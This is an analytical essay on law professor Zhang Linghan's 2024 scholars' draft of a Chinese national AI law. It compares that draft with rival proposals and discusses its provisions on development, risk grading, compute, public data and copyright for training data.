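# Zhang Linghan on balancing AI development and security in Chinese law

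## The 2024 scholars' draft and China's unfinished AI law

Zhang Linghan (张凌寒) is a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law in Beijing who studies how the law should deal with algorithms and AI. In March 2024 she and six co-authors published a full draft of a national AI law. China still had no such law in early November 2026, although the government first announced work on one in 2023. Chinese regulators instead rely on general statutes about data and cybersecurity, and on narrower rules for particular technologies such as recommendation algorithms and generative AI. Zhang argues that a national law should help the AI industry grow as well as control its risks, because falling behind in AI makes a country less secure. The scholars' draft, a proposal with no legal force, puts that argument into the form of a statute.

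### Zhang and her co-authors

Zhang came to AI from private law. Her profile by China University of Political Science and Law (2022) lists three degrees from Jilin University, time as a visiting scholar at Cornell, and a book on tort liability (the duty to compensate someone for harm) for virtual property online. Her later work is mostly on algorithm governance, the rules that should bind companies when software decides what people see or how they work. Her second book, *Governing Power*, also covers algorithm governance and won a Chinese prize for young legal scholars. By July 2026 she headed her university's research institute for AI law. In NetEase's *张凌寒：法律如何回应人工智能时代的责任追问？* (2026), an interview by the news site The Paper, she discussed who should answer for harm, for instance when a chatbot invents facts or an AI agent exceeds what its user authorised.

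She also has considerable access to government. She sits on expert committees at the Ministries of Industry and Information Technology and of Public Security, and has advised on several laws about data, platforms and algorithms. Global Times' *Seeking AI cooperation within consensus* (2023) introduced her as one of only two Chinese experts on the UN High-Level Advisory Body on AI, which advised the Secretary-General on international rules. TIME's *Zhang Linghan* (2024), from the magazine's list of influential people in AI, credits her influence with much of China's progress in regulating the technology. That is probably too generous, because the evidence TIME gives, her committee seats and consultation work, shows that ministries listen to her but doesn't tie any particular rule to her.

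Zhang was the lead drafter of the 2024 text. *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), the English translation from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists six other authors: Yang Jianjun of Northwest University of Political Science and Law, Cheng Ying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, Zhao Jingwu of Beihang University, Han Xuzhi of East China University of Political Science and Law, Zheng Zhifeng of Southwest University of Political Science and Law, and Xu Xiaoben of Zhongnan University of Economics and Law. Cheng, a senior engineer, is the only one from outside a university; the academy is a research institute under the industry ministry. An institute at Han's university posted the Chinese text on WeChat on 16 March 2024, days after the European Parliament voted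 for the EU's AI Act.

### How a Chinese law is made, and where scholars come in

Chinese statutes often start as entries in a legislative plan. The State Council, China's cabinet, publishes one each year that separates the bills it intends to send to the legislature, the National People's Congress (NPC), from those that ministries should only prepare. The full NPC meets once a year, and its Standing Committee passes most laws between those meetings. The Standing Committee has its own yearly plan and normally reads a bill up to three times before voting.

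At the Standing Committee's August 2026 session, the justice minister, He Rong, presented a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law on behalf of the State Council, according to Zhang and Peng's People's Daily report, *十四届全国人大常委会第二十四次会议审议多部法律草案和报告* (2026). Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) also lists a healthcare security bill at its third reading, a bankruptcy bill at its second and a bill against cross-border corruption at its first. The corruption bill became law on 6 November, less than eleven weeks after that first reading, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). So the Standing Committee can move quickly once it has a text. The AI law has been delayed at an earlier stage, while ministries and advisers were still working out what the draft should contain.

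Scholars can write their own draft before an official bill exists and comment on the official text later. When Zhang's draft was launched, the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, reported that scholars usually offer two or three versions ahead of an important law. Comments can also change an official bill. For example, the second draft of the bankruptcy bill tightened the restrictions on debtors after Standing Committee members, local authorities and experts warned that people might use personal bankruptcy to dodge their debts. Debtors would now need a court's permission to leave the country.

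A scholars' draft cannot enter the legislative procedure by itself. The Standing Committee can vote only after the State Council, or another body with the right to propose bills, submits a text, and that body doesn't have to use any of the scholars' wording. Trivium China's *The potential impact of China's draft AI laws* (2024) calls Zhang's text and a competing one unofficial "mock drafts", which is a roughly accurate description. The final article of Zhang's draft leaves the date of entry into force blank. The draft's influence is hard to measure because outsiders have no official text to compare it with. The government had not released one when Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024) summarised the process in April 2024, and none had appeared by early November 2026.

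*Chinese experts produce proposal for law to balance AI development, security needs* (2024), a report by the regulatory news service MLex, describes the experts as working "at the instigation of the government". That could mean a formal commission or just an encouraging word from a ministry. The Global Times quoted four of the draft's seven authors and mentioned no such request, though it reported that every member of the group had taken part in legislative work before. Some official encouragement would fit with Zhang's committee seats and Cheng's employer. But ministries often consult experts without ordering a draft law from them, and MLex's remark is thin evidence on its own. Official encouragement is a reasonable guess, but nothing in these reports supports the much stronger claim that the government endorsed the draft.

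### What the draft contains

The draft has 96 articles in nine chapters. The first chapter contains thirteen articles of general provisions. The second, on development and promotion, is the longest, with eighteen articles covering computing power, data, open-source software, funding and training. The next two cover users' rights, in nine articles, and the duties of developers and providers, in seventeen. The later chapters cover supervision, special uses such as medicine and driverless cars, international cooperation, legal liability, and definitions. Existing departments, rather than a new AI regulator, would supervise AI in their own fields under a national coordinating mechanism. Article 1, on the purpose of the law, follows the same order as the chapters, listing innovation and industry before national security and individual rights. The order shows what the authors wanted to stress,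 but it does not determine how a court or a ministry would weigh one aim against another.

Article 94 defines three roles used throughout the draft. Developers build AI products and services, providers offer them, and users use them. Suppose one company trains a model, a second sells a diagnostic service based on it, and a hospital buys the service. The first company is a developer, the second is a provider (and also a developer if it built the service itself), and the hospital is a user. "User" therefore includes organisations that use AI on other people. The patient has no role under Article 94, but Article 35 partly makes up for this by giving rights to anyone whose interests an AI product may significantly affect. They can ask the provider for an explanation, refuse a decision made by AI alone, and have it redone with a human taking part.

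The word *anquan* (安全) needs more care because it covers both "safety" and "security", and a translator has to choose between them. Article 15 requires *anquan* hardware and software for computing centres in order to protect supply chains, so there the word plainly means security. The choice is harder in Article 42. In English, it requires a "security risk assessment" before a product goes on offer, but the first thing developers and providers must check for is bias or discrimination, which few English speakers would call a security risk.

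The double meaning of *anquan* also affects the policy argument. Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reported in detail on a July 2024 speech about the future law by Wang Hongyu, a senior official in the NPC Standing Committee's legislative office. One of Wang's principles was that not developing is the greatest lack of *anquan* (不发展就是最大的不安全), which can mean either security or safety here. This is a familiar kind of argument about national security but a much odder one about safety, since building more copies of a faulty medical system doesn't make it less dangerous.

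### The official law from 2023 to November 2026

The State Council announced in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, that it would work towards an AI law, as DigiChina's *Forum* (2023) recounts. It listed a draft AI law in its 2023 plan, and again in its May 2024 plan, as an item to prepare for submission to the Standing Committee. Without waiting for the official text, a team led by Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a rival Model AI Law in August 2023, and Zhang's group followed with its own draft seven months later.

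Wang's speech was an early sign that the official law would take time. He wanted courts and lawmakers to start by interpreting existing law to cover questions such as the use of copyrighted works in training. Local governments or the State Council could then make rules for particular uses of AI, as they had for connected cars, and the legislature could pass short laws or amend old ones where the need was urgent. A general AI law would address the basic questions common to all of these. Geopolitechs concluded that China would not enact one for at least two or three years, and so far that forecast has been correct.

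Official wording became more guarded in 2025. Zhao Leji, who chairs the Standing Committee, told the NPC in March that the legislature would step up research on AI, the digital economy and big data. MLex's *China's top legislature charts deliberate path on AI, new tech legislation* (2025) interpreted this as caution about a comprehensive law, while industry wanted growth and rivalry with the United States was sharp. In June the Standing Committee announced a motion for an AI law, which Digital Policy Alert's *National People's Congress announced motion for development of Artificial Intelligence Law* (2025) recorded as under deliberation, but no published bill followed. In December Shi Jianzhong, a government adviser and a vice president of Zhang's own university, used the party's legal newspaper to call for progress on AI legislation, as MLex's *Top China legal adviser calls for advancing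 AI lawmaking* (2025) reported.

According to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research* (2026), Zhao said in his March 2026 work report that the legislature would formulate several laws that year, including one against transnational corruption and one on public-interest litigation by prosecutors. For AI, he promised only more research. By 6 November, the Standing Committee had adopted both of those laws but had no AI bill.

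Official language became more favourable to AI legislation again on 11 May 2026, when the State Council and the Standing Committee published their yearly plans. Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026) quotes both. The State Council undertook to speed up "comprehensive legislation" for the healthy development of AI. The Standing Committee asked the relevant bodies to proceed with research and drafting, and said it would schedule a review "depending on circumstances", without committing to a date. Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told the newspaper that the AI projects were on the preparatory list. He thought China should keep making rules field by field and pass a unified law when the time is right, because a general statute written too early might be reduced to vague principles.

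Zhang took a similar position in the July interview. She called AI legislation a system and thought it unrealistic to expect one law to solve everything. At the present stage, she said, a high-level law should settle basic principles and main concerns, and later laws could deal with particular technologies and uses. The 2024 draft goes further than this, with a whole chapter on special uses, from news to social bots. But that chapter's articles are short, and in *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》?* ("What kind of AI law does China need?"), Zhang (2024) had already recommended a law in the style of general provisions, with the rest to follow in steps.

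Chinese courts are already deciding AI-related disputes without a unified AI law. *Surge in AI-related court cases* (Zhang, 2026), by the South China Morning Post reporter Phoebe Zhang, describes a Hangzhou company that told a worker AI could replace him and dismissed him after he refused a demotion and a pay cut. The court ruled against the company under existing employment law. Experts in the article complain that the lack of a unified framework makes such cases harder, but a unified law would not automatically resolve them. Article 37 of the scholars' draft, for example, bars employers from dismissing someone on the basis of an AI decision alone, whereas the Hangzhou dispute was about a company that wanted AI to do the worker's job.

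Meanwhile, other lawmaking has continued much as Wang proposed. The traffic bill of August 2026 has a chapter on driverless vehicles, under which manufacturers and importers would take the penalties for traffic offences. In October, Liaowang's *AI立法地方探路* (2026) described local AI regulations as a way to find the path for later safety rules. That same month, Zhejiang University published another expert draft of a national law. According to Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026), it tries to address companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work and too many procedures before launch. The new draft suggests that scholars do not think the official text is finished.

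The most definite promises of 2026 came from the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency. ITHome reported in the headline of *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026) that the agency would speed up work on the AI Law, but the remarks in the article, from a press briefing on 31 July, are about innovation and risk monitoring. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director of one of the agency's departments, said more explicitly that China would accelerate "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation, along with rules on data, computing power and algorithms, and safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. Caixin reported his remarks in *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) and noted that the country still had no dedicated national AI law. Chen (2026) had reported the day before, in *司法部杨向斌：数字时代下应推进人工智能相关立法*, that a justice ministry official, Yang Xiangbin, had also called for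 progress on AI legislation.

None of these officials gave a date. The AI item that Xinhua reported from the Standing Committee's 6 November vote was the ratification of a treaty to set up a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

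## Zhang's case for a law that promotes development

Zhang gave her reasons for the draft in two papers from 2024. Her Law Science article covers the aim and form a Chinese AI law should have. The other is a short essay in *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* ("An AI law: necessity and feasibility"), a symposium by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) in Beihang University's social science journal. Five of her six co-authors also contributed to the symposium, as did Zhou Hui, whose team wrote the rival Model AI Law, so it is fairly easy to see where the two camps disagree.

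### From "leading chaser" to lighter duties

Zhang begins with China's position in AI. She calls the country a "leading chaser" (领先的追赶者), by which she seems to mean that it is ahead of most others but behind the United States, which she calls the "front-runner". Under fierce global competition, she writes, not developing is the greatest lack of *anquan*. She takes this line from Premier Li Qiang, citing a June 2023 newspaper report of his meeting with German business representatives. The legislative official Wang Hongyu used almost the same words in July 2024, so the line is closer to a common official slogan than to a finding about AI.

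If both claims are right, a law that slows Chinese firms does some damage to security, even if each of its rules prevents some harm. Zhang concludes that the law needs a separate chapter on promoting AI, built around algorithms, computing power and data. Zhang also argues that it should lighten the duties of ordinary providers and leave them some room for error, with reduced liability for firms that comply. Most of the rules would not apply to research or free open-source AI. Regulators could then concentrate on "critical AI", a small group of systems subject to extra safety duties.

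About a third of the essay is about protecting people, and this part is harder to fit with the rest. Zhang puts ethics review ahead of every other principle and says that innovation should never come at the expense of individual rights. But allowing room for error means that some errors will happen and some will hurt people. If a hiring tool wrongly rejects applicants and its maker escapes a penalty because it had a good compliance system, the applicants have still lost something. Zhang could answer that they keep their right to an explanation and a human review, but the essay has no general rule for choosing between rights and speed in such cases.

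Zhang wants a statute in the "general provisions" style (总则式). Chinese lawyers know this style from the Civil Code, whose first book sets rules that apply to all the later ones. An AI law of this kind would settle principles, roles and powers, and leave most details to later laws and regulations. Her co-author Zheng Zhifeng defends a similar idea in the symposium. He argues that even the Civil Code leaves a lot open and that AI changes too quickly for one statute to cover everything. Where experts still disagree, for instance about property rights in data, he would deliberately leave a gap for a later law to fill. The downside is that companies would learn little about their own duties from such a statute until ministries wrote the details.

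Zhang's risk grades are meant to deal with the same uncertainty. The authorities would grade AI by its importance to the economy and society, and by the harm it could do to national security, the public interest or individuals. They would revise the grades as the technology, the sector and the use changed. Suppose a chatbot's model first answers questions about parcel deliveries, and a hospital later uses it to decide which patients a doctor sees first. The authorities could put the hospital use in a stricter grade without asking the legislature to amend the law.

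### Which premises are factual

"Leading chaser" is a factual claim that may go out of date. In the symposium, Zhang's co-author Cheng Ying supported it by listing China's weaknesses: missing original theory, fragile supply chains, American pressure, and model developers who mostly trained on foreign open-source datasets. By July 2026 China's position looked stronger. A spokesman for the state planning agency, quoted in TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026), said that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had released open-source models with around a trillion parameters, and that downloads of Chinese models had passed 10 billion. These figures don't show that China has caught up, because size and downloads don't measure quality, but they do suggest that lawmakers should be careful about writing permanent concessions into a statute based on China's position in 2024. Ministries could revise the risk grades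 fairly easily, but changing the liability rules would take an amendment.

Zhang's argument also rests on the assumption that legal duties are slowing firms down. Angela Huyue Zhang, then a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, gives some reason to doubt this in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). China's 2023 rules on generative AI required many services offered to the public to get approval before launch. Regulators approved 11 firms' services about two weeks after the rules took effect, and had approved more than 40 models and applications by January 2024. Lawyers told Angela Zhang that by then many firms only had to register their security assessments.

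Cheng's evidence partly points the other way. Companies told her team that they couldn't work out how evaluations of large models related to ethics reviews, and many small firms knew little about the rules. These problems look more like confusion and paperwork than regulators refusing permission, so clearer procedures might help firms more than weaker duties would.

Concentrating supervision on a few systems works only if regulators can tell which ones are dangerous. *论人工智能立法的基本路径* (2024), an article on the basic path for AI legislation, objects that risks are hard to assess and classify, and that managing risk in this way lets some damage happen. Revisable grades are a reasonable answer to the first objection, since a regulator can correct a bad guess. They do less to prevent damage, because the correction may come only after someone has been hurt.

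The remaining disagreement is about values, because better data on the AI race can't settle how much risk a patient or job applicant should bear so that Chinese firms can move faster. Even members of the drafting group disagreed about this. Yang Jianjun, another co-author, calls *anquan* the precondition for AI's long-term development and wants the whole law to reflect it. Zhang supports safety duties too, but she considers slow development a danger in itself, which gives her a reason to accept more risk elsewhere.

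### What Zhang has said since

Zhang's fullest later statement in English is *Progressive AI regulation* (Zhang, 2026), a China Daily article from April 2026. She praises China for making "small, fast and targeted" rules as problems appear, and illustrates this approach with five regulations.

| Year | Regulation | Problem Zhang connects with it | Main requirements she describes |
|---|---|---|---|
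| 2022 | Provisions on algorithm recommendations | Information bubbles, manipulation of opinion, opaque decisions | Algorithm filing, security assessments, risk monitoring |
| 2022 | Provisions on deep synthesis (realistic AI-made images, audio and video) | Misinformation and misuse of people's identities | Labels, and checks by service providers on suppliers and users |
| 2023 | Interim Measures on generative AI services | Risks that can appear in many different uses | Duties on services, mainly about content security |
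| 2025 | Measures on labelling AI-generated content | The same confusion between real and fake content | More detailed labelling, with national standards |
| 2026 | Interim Measures on anthropomorphic AI services | Emotional dependency, isolation and manipulation | Telling users that they are dealing with AI, and extra protection for vulnerable groups |

The 2026 measures cover AI companions, among other things, which Roeingh (2026) describes in *Love, Simulated* as chatbots built for personal and emotionally intense conversation. Zhang's list includes nearly all the main technology-specific rules. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* lists the same five areas and adds AI ethics.

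Zhang suggests from these rules that good governance may depend less on "a unified grand design" than on responding to risks and improving the rules over time. But she also describes the present approach as part of a transition towards a "more comprehensive, higher-level AI legal framework", and says that the word "interim" in the 2023 measures leaves room for an AI law. She took the same position in her July 2026 interview.

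Zhang's main aim seems unchanged, though the order of steps is mostly different. In 2024 she wanted a general law first, with details to follow. By April 2026 many of the details existed but the general law didn't, and she presented that order as a strength. The setting is a reason for caution, because China Daily is a state newspaper aimed at foreigners and Zhang, as a government adviser, isn't an outside judge of these rules.

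One change goes beyond timing. In the 2024 essay, Zhang wanted the authorities to prepare for unforeseeable risks with monitoring, early warnings and emergency drills. The 2026 article praises rules that respond to observable risks "rather than hypothetical future scenarios". These positions are compatible if ministries write ordinary rules in response to events while a separate system monitors for disasters, but the 2026 article doesn't mention such a system.

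The five regulations also do not carry out most of her 2024 programme. They impose duties such as filing and labelling, but she had wanted support for industry and relief from liability as well. In *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues place ministry rules in the third of four tiers of Chinese legal authority, below national laws and State Council regulations. A ministry can order a platform to label a video, but it cannot waive a criminal penalty or rewrite copyright law, so those parts of Zhang's plan would still need a statute.

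Zhang may also be the "prominent Chinese legal scholar" who, according to MLex's *Chinese legal scholar calls for AI Law to boost development*, wants a law that promotes AI rather than only regulating it. The position fits Zhang's, but MLex's summary doesn't name the scholar. Other scholars hold the same view, including Zhi Zhenfeng, who told Legal Daily that legislation should give innovation and development a prominent place.

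### Zhou Hui's alternative: permits and a single regulator

Zhou Hui also wants a law that promotes development, but he thinks risk grades are a poor way to get one. He argues in the symposium that if the standards for each grade are unclear, firms can't plan and their compliance costs rise. He proposes a "negative list" of activities that need a licence. A company could go ahead with any project not on the list without asking for permission.

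The first version of the Model AI Law was quite strict about projects on the list. According to DigiChina's English translation, *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), a company would need a permit even for research and development on a listed product. It would have to be a legal entity established in China with a Chinese citizen in charge, and show that it had safety controls and an emergency plan. The regulator would have ten working days for a preliminary review and then 45 days to decide, with a possible ten-day extension. If a technical improvement changed the risks, the company would have to apply again.

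Version 1.0 had required filing for products and services not on the list. Version 2.0, from April 2024, eased this rule so that only providers with enough users would have to file. Smaller providers and pure developers would have no filing duty. Wang and colleagues call the Model AI Law centralised and precautionary and the scholars' draft flexible and tiered. This contrast is fair for listed systems, but it overstates the difference between the two proposals for an ordinary start-up.

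The 2025 revision, version 3.0, kept the licences. According to Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China* (2025), it added protection for whistleblowers who report serious risks or falsified safety assessments. It also required the government to review existing rules and change or abolish those that hold back innovation or weaken safety. Developers of open-source models could train on copyrighted online material unless its creators opted out, and a safe harbour would shield companies from some copyright claims. Most of these changes would help developers, so Zhou's team evidently thinks licensing is compatible with growth.

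Zhang's essay doesn't reply to Zhou directly, but it suggests an answer. A system is either on a list or off it, while grades let a regulator add duties gradually without stopping the firm's work. A two-month wait is long for a company that improves its model every few weeks. But a cautious regulator would want a delay before the launch of a system that could do severe and permanent damage, and here Zhou has the better argument.

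Zhang's claim about certainty is weaker than it first appears. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI pointed out in DigiChina's *Forum* that the balance between safety and innovation would depend on what went on the list, which the first draft left the regulator to decide and update from time to time. Under Zhang's grades, companies would likewise have to wait for officials to set the boundaries.

Zhou would give one national AI authority the main responsibility, so that several agencies don't check the same thing. Zhang's group prefers existing departments with a coordinating mechanism. The complaints about overlapping reviews that Cheng collected support Zhou, as do similar complaints behind the Zhejiang University draft of October 2026. Zhang could reply that a health regulator knows more about hospitals than a new AI office would. That argument seems right for medical software and driverless cars,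 but it is weaker for foundation models, which companies use in so many fields that no existing department is the obvious supervisor.

### The case against one big statute

Zhou Hanhua, who works at the same institute as Zhou Hui, doubts that China should regulate AI through one sweeping law. In *论我国人工智能立法的定位* ("On the positioning of China's AI legislation", 2024), he argues that officials have too often treated AI as a matter of information content, and that the law should treat it as a frontier technology and a productive force. He wants lawmakers to agree on basic principles of development and security, then amend, repeal or reinterpret the relevant rules in each branch of law. He reasons that mistakes in small changes are easier to fix than the damage a badly designed general statute could do.

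His own experience gives this some support. DigiChina's *Forum* recounts that a government office asked his team to work on a personal information law, and the team produced a draft in 2005. The effort then stalled for years. The law that took effect in 2021 shows little of that draft, because the technology and the surrounding law had changed so much.

Other scholars have since made similar arguments. Mei Xiaying (2025), in *人工智能立法的基本问题*, says the time isn't fully ripe for a unified law, partly because such a law needs a new and coherent subject, and scholars still disagree about the theory. Yao Xu of Fudan University also recommends moving fast in small steps, in Southern People Weekly's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026). Zhi would wait until lawmakers better understand how AI develops, how industry uses it and how existing rules work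 in practice.

Zhang accepts much of this in her 2026 article. The kind of statute she prefers, a short law that leaves gaps on purpose, reduces the danger that Zhou Hanhua describes because it has fewer detailed rules to get wrong. Dai Xin of Peking University gives her some support in the Legal Daily interview, where he says he wants legislation to concentrate on a top-level framework that identifies the important values and settles who decides what.

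The record of piecemeal rules so far also supports her case. As the table shows, they focus heavily on content and labelling, a focus Zhou Hanhua dislikes. Small steps won't correct that if the same internet regulator keeps taking most of them. *中国人工智能治理体系构建的需求、经验与路径*, an article on China's AI governance system, adds that the mix of policy documents and sector laws has led to fragmentation and slow responses. A general law could give ministries a shared direction. But supporters of piecemeal rules can fairly ask why a few amendments and a State Council policy wouldn't achieve the same thing, and the strongest answer is still the narrow one that only a statute can provide certain powers.

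### Angela Zhang's warning about late rules

Both of those disputes are about how to help AI develop safely, whereas Angela Zhang asks whether the Chinese government is willing to regulate it strictly. She argues that the 2023 measures and several local AI laws offer the public little protection and mainly signal support for the industry. The state invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, and American limits on chip exports give it another reason to regulate them lightly. Light regulation may help Chinese firms for a while, she warns, but the rules could fall behind the technology until accidents or even disasters happen.

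Her evidence is strongest on enforcement. When she wrote in early 2024, nobody had used the recent AI laws to hold a Chinese AI company accountable for an AI-related infringement. Shenzhen and Shanghai had adopted risk-based rules without explaining how to classify the risks. The disasters, however, are a prediction. Her paper predates the scholars' draft, so she was criticizing the general approach rather than Zhang's text.

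The time China takes to regulate new technology has varied widely. In April 2018 app stores temporarily removed the news app Toutiao for spreading inappropriate content, which its owner blamed on its recommendation algorithm. Regulators ordered changes at the time, but the first dedicated rules on such algorithms took effect only in March 2022, almost four years later. Regulators moved much faster on generative AI. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and China's measures were in force by 15 August 2023.

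Nine months is quick for a regulator and may be fast enough for fake videos or addictive feeds, where officials can learn from early harm and limit the rest. It would be far too slow for a model that helped someone cause a disaster on its first day. Zhang has no good answer to that case in her 2026 article, where she praises rules that follow visible problems. Her 2024 essay deals with it better, because there she proposes extra duties for powerful foundation models before anything goes wrong and emergency drills for officials. China's leaders moved in a similar direction in April 2025, when a Politburo study session called for monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response, according to Concordia AI's newsletter.

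Angela Zhang's point about incentives is harder to answer. Lighter duties for most firms are defensible if regulators are strict with the few dangerous systems, but the companies that build those systems are likely to be the ones the state most wants to succeed. Zhang Linghan's essay explains which duties those companies should have, but not why a government trying to catch up quickly would enforce them.

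## Public support for compute and data, and supervised trials

Most sentences in the draft's chapter on promoting AI start with "the State encourages", "the State supports" or something similar. Such phrases, which are common in Chinese statutes, set priorities for ministries and give them a basis for spending money, but a company that gets nothing usually can't sue over it. A few provisions would do more. They would let officials replace the operator of a failing computing centre, require provinces to open up more data, and allow developers to train on some copyrighted works without permission. A later chapter would also give relief to firms in supervised trials.

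### Computing power

"Compute" is the processing capacity that developers need to train and run AI models. Article 10 of Zhang and colleagues' draft would commit the state to building more of it and connecting what exists. Under Article 16, the state would support public computing platforms and assure small and medium-sized firms of access to "inclusive public compute". The article sets no price, quota or deadline, so a start-up that a public platform turned away would have little basis for challenging the refusal.

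Article 15's rule on "secure and trustworthy" hardware and software is firmer, and operators would also have to inspect their facilities regularly. The hardware rule could hinder growth because the draft doesn't define "trustworthy". If ministries took the word to exclude foreign chips, some builders would have to wait for domestic ones.

The strongest power, at the end of Article 16, would let a provincial or national department appoint another operator to manage or take over a computing facility that runs into "significant risks" or whose operator can no longer run it. If a data centre's owner went bankrupt, for example, a new operator could keep the systems of hospitals and start-ups running while the courts dealt with the debts. That seems sensible, but "significant risks" might also cover a solvent company that officials distrust. The article has no rules on notice, compensation, appeal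 or how long a takeover may last.

### Public data, funding and insurance

Article 20 encourages companies and institutions to build good datasets, and calls for departments to coordinate the supply of data to the industry. Article 21 goes further, providing that provincial governments "shall" build public data pools for AI, release more data, and assure small firms and individual developers of fair use of it. This is a duty, but provinces could meet it by doing very little, because the article sets no minimum amount or timetable.

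Co-author Cheng Ying supplied the main evidence that China needs such help. In her contribution to the 2024 symposium, she reports that her team's survey work found Chinese datasets were slow to appear. Developers got most of their material from local government portals and major news sites. They struggled to obtain commercial data or the academic papers in CNKI, China's dominant journal database, and she largely blames intellectual property rules. She doesn't say how many companies were surveyed, so her account is better evidence of a shortage than of how much copyright contributed to it.

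Later work supports her view that there is a shortage of training data but suggests more causes. Lin (2025), in *我国AI训练数据生产流通的制约因素与应对策略研究*, describes Chinese training data as scarce, poor in quality and scattered. Lin recommends an intellectual property exemption, but also a national public data platform and clearer rules on personal information. The evidence from local government is more worrying for Article 21. Wang, He and Zheng (2026), in *人工智能公共语料库建设、共享与开放*, used case studies to examine why officials share so few text collections for AI. They found that officials often don't understand what AI developers need, gain little from sharing, lack the skills to do it, and fear blame if something goes wrong.

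A statutory duty might overcome some of the reluctance, but it wouldn't supply skills, and it could make nervous officials release only their safest and least useful files. A rule protecting officials who share data carefully and in good faith would probably help more, but the draft doesn't include one.

The other forms of support are less specific. Article 29 provides for special funding for basic research, help for new companies, and tax credits for firms running key projects, though only "in accordance with legal provisions", so the tax rules would still have to be set elsewhere. Public buyers would have to give priority to "safe and reliable" AI, a standard the article does not define. Article 26 encourages but does not require developers and providers to take out insurance, for instance against third-party claims.

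### Training on copyrighted works

Article 24 would have a more direct effect because it takes a right away from one private party and gives it to another. A developer could train a model on someone else's copyrighted data without permission or payment if the training passed three tests:

- The use differs from the data's original purpose or function.
- It doesn't affect the normal use of the data.
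- It doesn't unreasonably harm the owner's legitimate rights and interests.

The developer would also have to mark the source of the data "in a conspicuous manner". The draft calls this "reasonable use", the Chinese counterpart of American fair use.

The second and third tests already appear in China's Copyright Law, which applies them to a list of permitted uses such as private study and news reporting. The list does not include AI training, and Ma and Wang (2025), in *人工智能训练数据版权侵权风险规制*, conclude that the existing clause adapts poorly to the technology. Article 24 would fill the gap with a general test of purpose.

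A start-up that copies two million articles from a newspaper's online archive to train a model takes a considerable risk under present law. Ye, Zhao and Lu (2026), lawyers at the firm Han Kun, write in *AI 纠纷解决（二）* that loading and storing protected works for training without a licence is quite likely to infringe the right of reproduction. Large-scale scraping can also count as unfair competition, for example if it substantially replaces the original service.

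Under Article 24, the result would depend mostly on what the start-up is building. A customer-service assistant has a different purpose from informing readers and would not draw them away from the newspaper, so the start-up would probably pass the first two tests. If it is building an app that answers questions about the news, readers may use the app instead of the paper, and the start-up should fail the second test.

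The third test is harder, even for the customer-service assistant. The newspaper may already sell archive licences to AI companies, and it loses that income if they can train for free. If a court counts the lost fees as unreasonable harm, Article 24 won't help AI companies wherever a licensing market exists, but ignoring the fees may destroy that market. The draft has no guidance on which approach judges should take.

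Foundation models, the large general models on which other products are built, make this worse. A developer may train one before anyone knows whether it will be used in a shop's chatbot or a news app. Article 24 covers the use of data for training, and it is unclear whether a customer's later product could make that training unlawful. It is also unclear where the developer should mark its sources. Listing newspapers in the model's documentation would be easy, but labelling every answer would be nearly impossible because answers don't usually come from one identifiable article.

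Article 95 of the draft excludes research and free open-source AI from the law. Read literally, this frees them from the law's duties but also denies them the benefit of Article 24, so a company selling a closed model could use the archive under a rule that a university lab couldn't rely on. That result is almost certainly unintended, and a sentence limiting the exclusion to duties would fix it.

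Even a clear exception would do little to give developers access to CNKI, Cheng's example. Article 24 removes the need for permission and payment, but it doesn't require a database owner to provide a copy. CNKI could keep its papers behind a login, and a developer that broke in or breached its contract would face other legal claims.

### The objection from authors and publishers

Writers have asked for more protection, though not specifically in response to Article 24. *Guardrails needed for AI growth* (Cao, 2025) quotes a deputy head of the China Writers Association, surnamed Wu, who called it urgent to refine copyright standards for AI. The best argument for rights holders is that Article 24 would make them help pay for China's catch-up. AI companies pay for chips, electricity and engineers, but they could use a newspaper's work for nothing and then sell a product that might reduce demand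 for new reporting. The newspaper would have no right to opt out and might not learn of the copying until the model was on sale.

Cheng replies that American case law leans towards fair use and that Japan exempts training data from copyright limits. Both claims are too strong. American courts had not yet ruled on whether training a chatbot is fair use when she wrote in May 2024, and Japan's exception doesn't cover uses that unreasonably harm the copyright owner. Her point about competition still has some force, because a Chinese developer that must negotiate with thousands of publishers is at a disadvantage against a foreign one that doesn't have to.

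There are several compromises between free use and individual permission. Zhou Hui's contribution to the symposium proposes both fair use and statutory licensing, under which developers could use works without asking but would have to pay. The opt-out in his 2025 Model AI Law is another compromise. *AIGC大模型数据训练版权规制的终端转向*, an article on copyright and model training, finds both fair use and statutory licensing flawed and proposes controlling outputs instead. If a user got a model to reproduce a protected work, the provider would be liable unless it could prove that it had taken care to prevent copying and repeat infringement. This would protect the newspaper from a chatbot that reproduces its articles, but not from the bigger threat of a chatbot that learns from them and competes without copying their wording.

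An opt-out with payment for large commercial archives seems fairer than Article 24 as written. Small developers could still use most of the open web, and publishers that invest heavily in their material could bargain.

Chinese officials have put the idea behind Article 24 on their agenda but haven't settled its conditions. The State Council's *知识产权保护和运用“十五五”规划* (2026), its intellectual property plan for the five years to 2030, calls for better rules on algorithms and AI output but contains no exception for training. The National Copyright Administration's plan followed in September. According to China Daily's *China unveils copyright plan for 2026-30* (2026), it includes a fair-use system for training data that should balance innovation with creators' rights. MLex's *China's latest copyright strategy calls for rules on training data, generative AI* (2026) notes that China's highest court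 has left these issues unresolved.

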